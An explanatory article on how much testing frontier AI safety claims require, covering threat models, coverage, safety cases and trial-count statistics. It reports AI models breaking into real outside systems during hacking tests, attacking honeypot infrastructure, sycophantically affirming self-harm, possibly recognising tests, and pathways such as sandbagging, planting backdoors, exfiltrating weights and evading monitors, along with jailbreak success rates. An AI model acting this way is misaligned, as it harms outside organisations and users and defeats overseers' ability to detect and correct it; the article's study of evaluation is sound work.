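# How much testing a safety claim about a frontier AI model requires, and how that grows with capability

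## What safety claims and evaluation coverage are

A safety claim about an AI model is a statement that the model's risk of a named harm is below a stated level under stated conditions of use. Developers make these claims when they release a model, and regulators and outside experts must judge them. The evidence comes largely from evaluations, which are planned tests of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. How much testing a claim needs depends on how developers word it and how much of its scope they have tested.

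The claims with the highest stakes concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Because which models qualify changes over time, lawmakers use computing power as a stand-in. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold for "systemic risk" at 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of computer arithmetic) spent on training, and California's SB 53 uses 10²⁶. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as frontier if it meets either threshold or shows dangerous abilities, whatever its size, since a developer could otherwise avoid the label by training a small but dangerous model.

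### Ability, tendency and safeguards

Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it tested the model's ability to do harm, its tendency to do harm without being asked, and the strength of the safeguards around it. The results in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) show how different these measurements are.

To test ability, OpenAI used ExploitBench, a set of tasks in which a model must turn known security flaws into working attacks, or exploits. Astra scored 100%. Because the answers might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI then built a new set from 20 severe, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. Astra again did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two unreported flaws.

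Tendency is what a model does when nobody has asked it to cause harm. OpenAI's agents had earlier broken into another organisation's systems while working on a hacking benchmark, so the company turned the benchmark's hardest tasks into "honeypots", which are simulated settings where the model could attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests, and Astra in none. How much Astra's result proves depends on how many times OpenAI ran the test and how closely the simulation resembled real work.

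The safeguard test used jailbreaks, prompts that attackers write to get around a model's refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of the forbidden hacking requests in OpenAI's jailbreak set, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The other 8.5% got past Astra's own refusals, but in the real product they would also have to get past automated filters and monitoring.

These figures are not interchangeable, partly because the test conditions differ. The ability scores come from a version of Astra with the extended access that OpenAI gives to people who defend computer systems, and the honeypot tests deliberately ran without the usual hacking safeguards. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, a brief from an industry body, separates tests of maximal capability, which evaluators run before safeguards are added and with every tool they have, from safeguard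 tests, which they run afterwards. The Forum also lists "uplift studies", which measure ability by having one group work on a risky task with the model and another with only a web search. The difference in their results is the model's contribution. The Forum has no separate category for tendency, which is probably the hardest of these properties to test because the evaluator has to guess which situations would bring the behaviour out.

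### From "the model is safe" to a testable claim

Test results cannot support the bare statement "the model is safe", because no result could contradict it. Vishwarupe and colleagues point out that a benchmark percentage is only a description until someone uses it to argue that a model is ready for release or that its safeguards suffice. That argument depends on a judgement about how much risk is acceptable, which needs to be explicit.

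Testing a safety claim starts with a threat model, which describes how a harm would come about, including who or what causes it, by which steps and with what abilities. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, includes a threat model in which a "novice" with basic technical training uses the model to make a known biological or chemical weapon. OpenAI divides the biological version into five stages, from the idea to the release of the agent, and tests how much the model helps at each stage. A different threat model, such as an expert team searching for a new pathogen, would require different and harder tests.

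Take hacking as a worked example, with invented figures. "The model is safe" might become:

> With 95% confidence, an attacker who can use any published jailbreak but cannot retrain the model gets a working exploit for an unpatched flaw out of the public version in fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts.

The sentence names a harm (a working exploit for an unpatched flaw), a tolerated rate (1 in 1,000 attempts) and the conditions of use (the public version, published jailbreaks, no retraining). The 95% describes the test procedure, which a model with a true rate of 1 in 1,000 or worse would pass at most 5% of the time.

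Each part of a safety claim affects how much testing it requires. If the developer plans to publish the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), attackers can retrain the model, so evaluators have to try that too. Somebody also has to decide what counts as "working". *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) explains that the scoring rule defines the event evaluators count, so a stricter judge who also flags borderline answers will find a higher rate of harm in the same model.

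Even a precise claim can be too weak for its purpose. If attackers make a million attempts, a success rate just under 1 in 1,000 still gives them nearly a thousand exploits. The harm OpenAI ultimately wants to prevent is also far larger than one exploit. It defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Developers need further argument to get from a rate of bad answers to a probability of catastrophe, and they increasingly try to set it out in a safety case, a structured argument with evidence for each step.

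Real claims are often looser than the invented one. Two of the main claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) are that its models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities" and that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment (a model's pursuit of aims its developers did not intend) is "very unlikely". Anthropic breaks these claims down into sub-claims and names specific pathways to harm, which is much better than just calling the models "safe". But a reader has to put a number on "very unlikely" to work out how many tests would justify it, and showing that a risk is below 1 in 50,000 takes far more evidence than showing that it is below 1 in 50.

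### Coverage

Coverage is how much evaluators have tested the subject of a safety claim. Its three dimensions are the range of situations, the number of trials (independent runs of a test) and the thoroughness of each test. For the exploit claim, the range is the kinds of software, jailbreak methods and conversation lengths evaluators try, and the number of trials is how many times they try each. Thoroughness depends on how skilled the attackers are, how long they persist, and what tools and computing power the model gets.

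A test programme can be strong on one dimension and weak on the others. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) includes a simulation on more than 54,000 tasks from the company's internal use of Codex, its coding agent, in which Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The number of runs is large, but they all come from one company's use of one product. In the expert-led part of OpenAI's hacking assessment, specialists worked on a very narrow range of targets, a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, but in enough depth for Astra to produce a complete attack that broke out of the browser and ran commands on the host machine.

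The usual shorthand for this trade-off is breadth and depth. Breadth is the number and variety of threat models, tasks and conditions that evaluators test. Depth is the effort they spend on a single question, in trials, expert time, computing power and realism. OpenAI's framework separates the two. Every model it covers goes through "Scalable Evaluations", which are automated tests with thresholds set in advance. "Deep Dives", which may involve laboratory studies or outside experts, follow only if the company's Safety Advisory Group wants more evidence. If the automated scores stay below the thresholds, the group may conclude that the model lacks the dangerous capability and recommend nothing further. A gap in the automated tests can therefore end the evaluation before a Deep Dive takes place.

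An evaluation with low coverage is a spot check that samples a few of the ways a harm could arise. It can be very useful for finding a fault, since one confirmed fault refutes a claim that there are none. If it finds nothing, it supports a conclusion only about the cases it sampled. A safety claim needs an assessment, which covers the relevant actors, steps and conditions well enough to support a conclusion about the whole risk area. Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst the model could do. They cite OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o. The company's evaluations reportedly missed the model's excessive eagerness to agree with users, which led it to affirm some users' unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm.

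### The evals gap

In November 2024, Apollo Research, which builds and runs evaluations, warned in its post *The Evals Gap* that the tests needed for rigorous safety statements could outpace those available, in both quality and number. The post's title gave a name to the worry that spot checks were being used as assessments.

The post argues that a more capable model needs more testing because it can do more things; GPT-4 has many more uses than GPT-2 had. The tests also take more work, because a list of questions is not enough to test a model that carries out long tasks on a computer. And once results determine what happens to products worth billions, developers have a motive to dispute them, so the tests must withstand more scrutiny. Meanwhile, new tests arrive slowly, since a single good suite can occupy a small team for months. Apollo Research suggests that running the tests may be only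 about a tenth of the total effort. It cites SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 programming problems that many people used as a proxy for a model's ability to do AI research. A significant number of the problems turned out to be underspecified or impossible, and software engineers had to check samples by hand to produce a sound version.

The post raised the question of an evaluation gap but is weak evidence that one existed in 2024. Apollo Research based its finding of low coverage on conversations with developers, government institutes, academics and other evaluators, and acknowledged in a footnote that it relied on its own readings of those conversations, without structured interviews. It did not count the tests required or the tests available, so the size of the gap, and whether it was growing, remained a matter of impression. Apollo also had an interest in the conclusion, since the post ends with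 a call to fund the kind of work it does. The post's optimistic claim that more money, people and time would solve all of these problems is no better supported. Apollo acknowledged that nobody has a way to put an upper bound on a model's abilities through evaluations, and it is not obvious that more money would produce one.

Casper and colleagues, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, conclude that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful ability or behaviour. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often have limited access and little time. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that it was becoming harder to confidently rule out that its models had crossed one of its thresholds for automated AI research, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than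 the company would like.

But a developer may be unable to rule out an ability either because its tests are too weak or because the model really has the ability. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the highest level of hacking ability in its framework, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Three weeks and several evaluations later, the company concluded that Astra had reached that level.

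### What hangs on the results

OpenAI requires a model with "High" capability to have sufficient safeguards before release, and a model with "Critical" capability to have them during development as well. Astra was its first model at the Critical level, so OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened and tested the safeguards. It also planned to limit access to the most advanced hacking functions at first. The release then depended on a further claim, that the safeguards reduced the risk enough, and that claim needed its own evaluations.

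OpenAI now also requires Astra-class models to go through an alignment evaluation that can block them from internal use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in late September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.

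Anthropic ties its decisions to evaluations more loosely than it once did. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company promised in the first version of its policy to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July still lists capability thresholds, including significant help with chemical or biological weapons and the automation of AI research. It recommends that developers make a "strong argument" at each threshold that catastrophic harm will not follow. But Anthropic treats these as recommendations for the whole industry that it cannot promise to follow alone, and it says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. This leaves room for better tests,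 but it also means that outsiders cannot check in advance how much testing would be enough.

The company can still hold models back. On 30 November 2026, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposes legislation that would include risk assessments, testing and auditing, and evaluators embedded in AI companies.

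In the European Union, Article 55 of the AI Act already requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them using standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art. One way to comply is to follow a voluntary Code of Practice. Its fourth commitment requires signatories to set criteria for acceptable risk and use them to decide whether to go ahead with developing, selling or using a model. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, signatories must define measurable risk tiers in advance, so that they cannot relax their standards when a release is near, and they are supposed to release a model only when every systemic risk is at an acceptable level. But providers set that level themselves, and it largely determines how much testing their safety claims need.

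## What evidence each kind of safety claim needs

Once a developer has decided how much risk is acceptable, it has to argue that its model stays below that level. A safety case sets out the full argument, of which test results are only one part. The author starts from a top claim, splits it into sub-claims until each is narrow enough to support with evidence, and lists the assumptions that must hold for the evidence to count. Other safety-critical industries already use safety cases. In September 2026 OpenAI called them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

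Take the invented claim that attackers who use published jailbreaks get a working exploit in fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts. A safety case for it would need at least these sub-claims:

- The model's refusals and the product's filters together stop nearly every attack in a test set. The evidence is a large jailbreak test on the public version.
- The attacks in the test set are as good as those that real attackers use. The evidence is a survey of published jailbreaks, plus attempts by hired experts to do better.
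- The scoring rule catches the exploits that work. The evidence is a sample that specialists check by hand.

The case also assumes that the filters run on all traffic and that nobody steals the weights or changes the model after the test.

When a safety claim depends on several sub-claims all being true, the evidence for each sub-claim must meet a higher standard than the overall claim does. The chance that at least one sub-claim is false can be as high as the sum of their individual chances of being false. For ten sub-claims that are each 95% certain, that is up to 50%, or about 40% if the errors are independent. To guarantee 95% certainty in the overall claim, a developer would need about 99.5% certainty in each of the ten. Overlapping layers of protection help because harm occurs only if several layers fail together, but they help much less if the same weakness defeats all of them.

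The evidence a safety case needs also depends on the kind of claim. A developer can argue that the model cannot cause the harm, that safeguards would stop people from misusing it, that the model could act harmfully but would not, or that it adds little to an existing risk.

### The model lacks the ability

To support an inability claim, evaluators have to make a serious effort to draw out the model's best performance. They don't have to reproduce the harm, because they can test an easier task that the harm requires. For example, a model that cannot answer basic questions about a failed laboratory procedure cannot coach a novice through making a pathogen. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) suggest in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* that human expert performance is a natural cut-off for chemistry and biology tests, and that scores below it help rule out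 the risk.

Inability is the easiest safety claim to support. A novice who relies on the model at every stage of making a weapon will fail if the model cannot help with one of them, so the evaluator only has to show convincingly that the model fails at one necessary stage. The evaluator also does not have to guess which tricks attackers will try or what the model is inclined to do, since neither matters if the model lacks the ability. But the claim is easy to support only while the model is well short of the danger level. Close to that level, the evaluator needs harder tasks and more effort to be sure that a failure reflects a real lack of ability.

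A single success refutes the claim that a model cannot do a task, but not the weaker and more common claim that the model cannot do it reliably.

Testing cannot show that the harm requires the skill tested. That judgement has to come from people who know how weapons are made or how intrusions unfold. The format of a test can also hide a gain in ability. Reed and colleagues describe a virology test on which OpenAI reported 59% for both o3 and the older o1, using a version in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which built the test, recommends asking for all the correct answers, and under that rule o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. Scores on the easier version may have reached their ceiling.

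Models eventually start to pass the ability tests, and claims about what they cannot do must then rest partly on judgement and extrapolation. METR, an independent group that evaluates frontier models, ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release in June 2026. METR (2026) reported that Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model it had tested had solved, and that these tasks could not put an upper bound on the model's abilities. METR still thought Mythos 5 probably could not "fully and reliably" automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based that view partly on the model's mistakes, such as poor choices about which measures of success to pursue, and partly on the trend from earlier models and a little extra information from Anthropic.

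A developer whose model has clearly passed the threshold can no longer argue that the model is safe because it lacks the capability. OpenAI concluded that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Its safety claim about hacking therefore has to rely on safeguards and on the model's own behaviour.

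### Safeguards stop misuse

A safeguard claim covers the whole product, so evaluators have to attack all of it. Astra's 91.5% refusal rate describes only one layer. Evaluators also need to know which of the requests that aren't refused the filters catch, and how skilled attackers adapt once they have seen the defences.

One jailbreak refutes a claim that nobody can get past the safeguards, so a sensible developer instead claims that attacks rarely succeed or take a lot of effort. Even then, testers might find a method only once in 1,000 attempts, but if the finder publishes it and it works for everyone who copies it, that rate no longer predicts how often attacks will succeed. The developer can block the method, but it then has to repeat some of the testing because its earlier results came from an older system.

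Testing the safeguards also cannot show that they are switched on. Anthropic had used blocking classifiers, automated filters meant to stop help with biological weapons, since May 2025, but they did not run on chats with its contractors until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The classifiers may have worked well wherever they ran, and no jailbreak test of them would have found the gap. Anthropic worsened one of its chemical and biological risk ratings in retrospect, according to a security blog's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A safeguard claim therefore needs operational checks, such as comparing the traffic the product handled with the traffic the filters processed.

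### The model would not act harmfully

To support a claim about tendency, evaluators put the model in situations where it could do harm and has some reason to, and record what it does. There have been many counterexamples. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, reported on a hacking exercise in which Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the hacking safeguards that Anthropic includes in its general releases. In nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

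Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases, in which Claude models broke into outside systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them. Anthropic found three of the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The scan missed the fourth because it left out a set of transcripts from other runs with internet access. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

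Claude models overstepped in about a fifth of runs in one exercise and very rarely across a much larger body of tests. An average over all of them would be a poor guide to either. A tendency claim has to name the situations it covers, and a counterexample in one of them forces the developer to narrow it. Anthropic judged the behaviour in its four incidents misaligned, because the models pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but it found no attempt at concealment. Anthropic therefore has to narrow a claim like "Claude does not break into real systems" to something like "Claude does not secretly break into real systems". The narrower claim is harder to test, because tests are most likely to miss hidden misbehaviour.

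A model might also behave well in a test because it would do so anywhere, or because it recognises the test. METR (2026) raised the second possibility, known as evaluation awareness, as its main disagreement with an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage. Training may also have taught the model to do well on alignment benchmarks and little else. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that outsiders find it hard to tell whether this has happened. Test results alone cannot show which explanation is correct, so a developer also needs evidence about how it trained the model and how the model behaves in ordinary use.

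### The model adds little to existing risk

A marginal-risk claim is a comparison, so the evaluator has to test the alternative as well as the model. An uplift study does this directly. An easier method is to run the new model and models already on the market through the same tasks.

A single counterexample is much weaker evidence against a claim that a model adds little to what novices can already do. A novice who completes a dangerous task with the model's help might have completed it without the model, so only the difference in success between groups with and without the model counts. Showing that a free tool already gives the same help is fairly strong evidence for the claim.

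No experiment can show which comparison is right or whether the existing risk is tolerable. Suppose 2% of novices succeed at some dangerous task with the tools available today, and each new model adds one percentage point. After ten developers each release a model, 12% of novices would succeed, even though each developer could truthfully say that its release added little. A claim about marginal risk is therefore a poor substitute for a claim about total risk. Anthropic's August 2026 report assesses both, and in *Anthropic Risk Report* the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz counts this in its favour.

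### Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic's 186-page report covers its models as of 15 July 2026. Its misalignment section mainly concerns Mythos 5 and "Model 2", a slightly more capable model that Anthropic uses only internally. The threat model is an AI that uses its access inside an organisation to tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe. Anthropic lists eight pathways. For example, the AI could quietly hold back effort on safety research, plant backdoors in code for later models to use, copy its own weights out of the company, or undermine decisions in major governments.

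Misalignment can be known or unknown. If unknown, it can be pervasive, appearing across a broad range of inputs, or context-dependent, appearing only under conditions narrow enough for training and testing to miss. For each type, Anthropic breaks the risk into three factors:

risk = probability that the misalignment occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that nobody prevents

Eight claims then argue that the total is low. They rest on quite different kinds of support.

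| Anthropic's claim | What mainly supports it |
|---|---|
| 1. The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight deliberately | Evaluations of hidden reasoning and of disguised or selective actions |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Experience of the misbehaviour seen so far, which Anthropic judges not to be catastrophic |
| 3. Unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Experience with earlier models, experiments in training models to be misaligned, review of the training process, and an alignment assessment |
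| 4. Expected harm from unknown, severe, context-dependent misalignment is low | Weaker versions of the evidence for Claim 3, plus a judgement that the models are not capable enough to complete the pathways |
| 5. Harm from known or context-dependent misalignment is likely to be mitigated | Monitoring and security controls |
| 6. Harm from unknown pervasive misalignment is somewhat likely to be mitigated | Monitoring and security controls, with little confidence |
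| 7. The threat modelling is sufficient | Judgement |
| 8. Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | Judgement about how hard it would be and who would want to do it, plus monitoring |

Only the claim about covert capabilities rests mainly on evaluations, but much of the remaining argument depends on that claim. The argument that pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" combines four findings that Anthropic states more weakly, two as "unlikely" and two as "somewhat unlikely". Combining them is reasonable if they are independent. But if a model could hide its aims, the clean record of earlier models and the clean alignment assessment would both lose their value as evidence.

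In an invented example, the alignment evidence supports a 1 in 100 chance of pervasive misalignment, and monitoring would let through a tenth of the harm. The expected harm is then a thousandth of what an unchecked misaligned model would do. If the model has covert capabilities, the alignment evidence no longer justifies a probability below 1 in 10, and monitoring stops nothing. The expected harm is then a tenth of that amount, which is a hundred times higher, because both estimates depended on the false sub-claim that the model has no covert capabilities. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one did.

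The argument from monitoring has a similar weakness. Anthropic argues that most of the internal pathways to catastrophic harm would take a model many attempts, that many of those attempts would happen where the company monitors, and that the company would catch at least one and respond. If monitoring independently catches each attempt with probability *d*, the chance of catching at least one of *m* attempts is 1 − (1 − *d*)<sup>*m*</sup>. With a 10% chance per attempt and 20 attempts, the chance is about 88%. If every attempt happens in the same unmonitored place, the chance is zero. Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic would notice, because it overlooked its models' accidental internet access until an incident at OpenAI prompted a large review of old transcripts.

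Mowshowitz also disputes the claim that harm from unknown pervasive misalignment is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. He argues that if such misalignment existed, Anthropic would already have failed to detect it and would probably fail to contain it too. He also objects that ruling out the eight pathways Anthropic thought of provides little evidence about the dangers it did not think of, unless the list works like a held-out test that nobody saw while building the defences.

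Anthropic states four limitations of its own:

- The models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.
- Abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as models grow.
- Evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.
- Some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find, and more harmful, than it expects.

Taken at face value, the claims imply a "very low" risk, which was Anthropic's rating in February. The company later raised its rating to "low" because of greater uncertainty.

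### METR's two reviews

In METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic, as their best guess, that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods in use would have detected a higher risk. After reading examples in the internal version that Anthropic left out of the public one, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

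Anthropic and METR therefore reached the same rating for different reasons. Anthropic relied heavily on tendency and monitoring, while METR mostly accepted an inability claim. If the July models were safe mainly because they were not capable enough to be dangerous, their safety is poor evidence that a more capable successor would be safe, even if Anthropic trains and monitors it the same way.

The section on automated research had already drawn criticism in the February report, where Anthropic argued, partly from a survey of how staff used its models, that the risk of catastrophe from the models automating research was very low. In May, METR (2026) objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research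 before automating it fully. METR still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own evaluations and the absence of public reports of the model automating any key field, but it would probably have disagreed on the report's evidence alone.

The security blog's *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* reports that Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability had saturated by August. On a measure of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "low". In November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which Anthropic had given it extensive non-public data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but it thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's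 early warning threshold. An early warning is supposed to leave time to prepare, but almost four months after the date in question, METR could say only that a crossing was plausible, even with unusually good access.

### What developers report, and what they have changed

METR could dispute Anthropic's reasoning because Anthropic had written it down. In 2025, critics complained that developers published test scores and reassuring conclusions but explained little of the reasoning that connected them. OpenAI, for example, reported that o3 matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests, yet concluded that its models were only "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats. It did not explain how it had reached that conclusion from the scores, or what scores would have led to a different one. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4 was below its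 thresholds of concern for biological weapons, but mostly left out what the thresholds meant and which tests it had relied on to decide this.

The companies may still have been right. A model can do very well on short, self-contained questions and be much less useful in a long, messy project, so a high score does not prove that it is dangerous. But a developer who discounts high scores for this reason can no longer use the test as evidence of safety and has to provide other evidence.

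Reed and colleagues used STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmark tests, to check the spring 2025 reports on o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which they chose partly because the reports were unusually detailed. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met at least partly by at least one report. No report met the other seven, which included full details of elicitation and a concrete statement of what result would prove the developer's conclusion wrong. The best-documented test in the Claude report met 11 of 23 applicable criteria at least partly, the best for o3 met 11 of 20, and the best for Gemini met 5 of 19.

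Some omissions changed how the results looked. For example, Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human expert scores to the same six tests, the model beat the experts on three and plausibly matched them on the other three. STREAM measures only reporting, so a developer could document a weak test perfectly, but the documentation would let readers see that the test is weak.

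Anthropic began to publish fuller arguments later that year. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the company's deployed models and put the risk of sabotage contributing to a catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". METR reviewed that report too. The February and August 2026 reports followed. OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework in May explaining how its practices fit the new legal requirements in California and the EU.

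In September 2026, Cotra still found companies' claims about losing control of AI "far too high-level and imprecise" to verify or disprove, and wrote that no company's public claims covered all the important questions. She would rather have outside investigators form their own hypotheses and publish the evidence than audit a finished safety case, because she thinks nobody yet understands the risk well enough to set an auditing standard. That is a fair objection to treating a safety case as a certificate, but a weaker one to writing it, since investigators can at least see from a written argument which assumptions to challenge.

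In September 2026 OpenAI was still working on a framework for safety cases. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, a model must now pass a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. The company also runs frontier training without live internet access, has its strongest models continually test the containment, and can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. An outside evaluator with access could check the 35-second figure by timing a halt. The containment tests are harder to judge, because their value depends on how many ways out the models tried and how hard they tried.

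## How many trials bound a rate of harmful behaviour

Before running any trials, a developer can calculate how many a safety claim needs. The calculation starts from the harm rate the developer wants to rule out, where the harm rate is the probability that a single trial shows the harmful behaviour under a fixed test procedure and scoring rule.

### The rule of three

Suppose a model behaves harmfully in a fraction *p* of trials. Each trial is then clean with probability 1 − *p*. If the trials are independent, all *n* of them are clean with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To rule out the rate *p* with 95% confidence, the developer needs enough trials to bring that probability down to 5%:

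(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*. Ruling out a harm rate of 1% at 95% confidence takes 299 clean trials, and ruling out 0.1% takes 2,995. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6, and ruling out 0.1% takes 4,603.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand formalised the bound in a medical journal in 1983, and doctors use it to limit how common a complication could be when nobody has seen it yet. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) describes the same problem in reliability engineering, where the obvious estimate from a record with no failures is a failure rate of zero, which is useless for avoiding risk.

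By the same rule, *n* clean trials put an upper limit of about 3/*n* on the harm rate. In OpenAI's honeypot tests, Astra never attacked the surrounding security infrastructure. If OpenAI ran 50 such tests, that result would put the upper limit on the attack rate at about 6%. With 1,000 tests, the limit would be about 0.3%.

The invented claim that attackers get a working exploit in fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts therefore needs 2,995 attacks that all fail. One successful attack does not refute the claim, but a test plan that tolerates one success needs about 4,740 attempts for the same 95% confidence, and a plan that tolerates two needs about 6,300. The developer has to choose the plan in advance, because adding trials until the results are good enough gives an unsafe model more than a 5% chance of passing.

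### What the 5% means

The 5% is the chance that a model with the harm rate in question passes the test. This differs from the chance that a model that passed is unsafe, which also depends on how likely the model was to be unsafe before the test.

Suppose 100 models each go through 299 trials. Half have a harm rate of 1%, which the developer considers unsafe, and half have a rate of 0.1%, which it accepts. Two or three of the unsafe models pass, along with about 37 of the acceptable ones, so around 6% of the models that pass are unsafe. If 90 of the 100 models were unsafe instead, with the same test and confidence level, four or five unsafe models and about seven acceptable ones would pass, so 38% of the models that pass would be unsafe.

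A zero-failure test also often rejects good models. In the example, a model with the acceptable failure rate of 0.1% has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299 trials. A developer that wants its model to pass reliably needs either a model with a failure rate far below the limit or a longer test that allows a few failures.

### How far a clean result should shift belief

Bandana Kaur's *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* brings prior beliefs into the calculation. The evaluator compares two possibilities, a high harm rate and an acceptable one, and starts with some odds between them. A clean result multiplies the odds of the high rate by the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of a clean result at the high rate divided by the chance at the acceptable rate:

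likelihood ratio = [(1 − *p*<sub>high</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>low</sub>)]<sup>*n*</sup>

A likelihood ratio close to 1 means that the result is very weak evidence. Kaur sets the acceptable rate at half the high one because safety reports most commonly claim a 50% reduction. If 520 prompts produce no harmful behaviour, the ratio for a high rate of 0.1% and an acceptable rate of 0.05% is 0.77. Someone who began with even odds would lower the probability of the high rate only to 44%. If the rates are instead 1% and 0.5%, the same result would lower it to about 7%.

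To reach a chosen ratio τ, the evaluator needs approximately

*n* ≈ ln(1/τ) / (*p*<sub>high</sub> − *p*<sub>low</sub>)

The choice of τ depends on what mistakes cost. Suppose that releasing an unsafe model is *L* times as costly as needlessly delaying an acceptable one. Release then makes sense only once the odds of the high rate are below 1 to *L*, so the clean result has to supply a ratio of

τ = 1 / (*L* × prior odds of the high rate)

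A regulator who considers an unsafe release 100 times as costly as a delay, and who starts from even odds, needs a ratio of 0.01. Kaur calculates the number of clean trials for this and for weaker claims:

| What the clean result achieves | Harm rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves the odds of the high rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| An unsafe model passes less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
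| Cuts the odds of the high rate tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cuts the odds of the high rate a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The number of trials needed depends more on how low a rate of harmful behaviour the developer has to demonstrate than on exactly how bad a catastrophe would be. Demonstrating a rate ten times lower takes ten times as many trials. But if the regulator decided that an unsafe release was 10,000 times as bad as a delay, the number of trials would only double, because it grows with the logarithm of that ratio.

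Kaur takes 100,000 trials as the practical maximum, which rules out everything in the last column. A model with a harm rate of 1 in 100,000 would pass that many trials without a failure 37% of the time. But this maximum is an assumption that depends heavily on what each trial costs. OpenAI's simulation of Codex use already covered more than 54,000 tasks, while it would be hard to run 1,000 trials in a laboratory study with human novices. Kaur's limit also applies to fixed sets of prompts. Skilled attackers who adapt to the model can get much more evidence from each trial.

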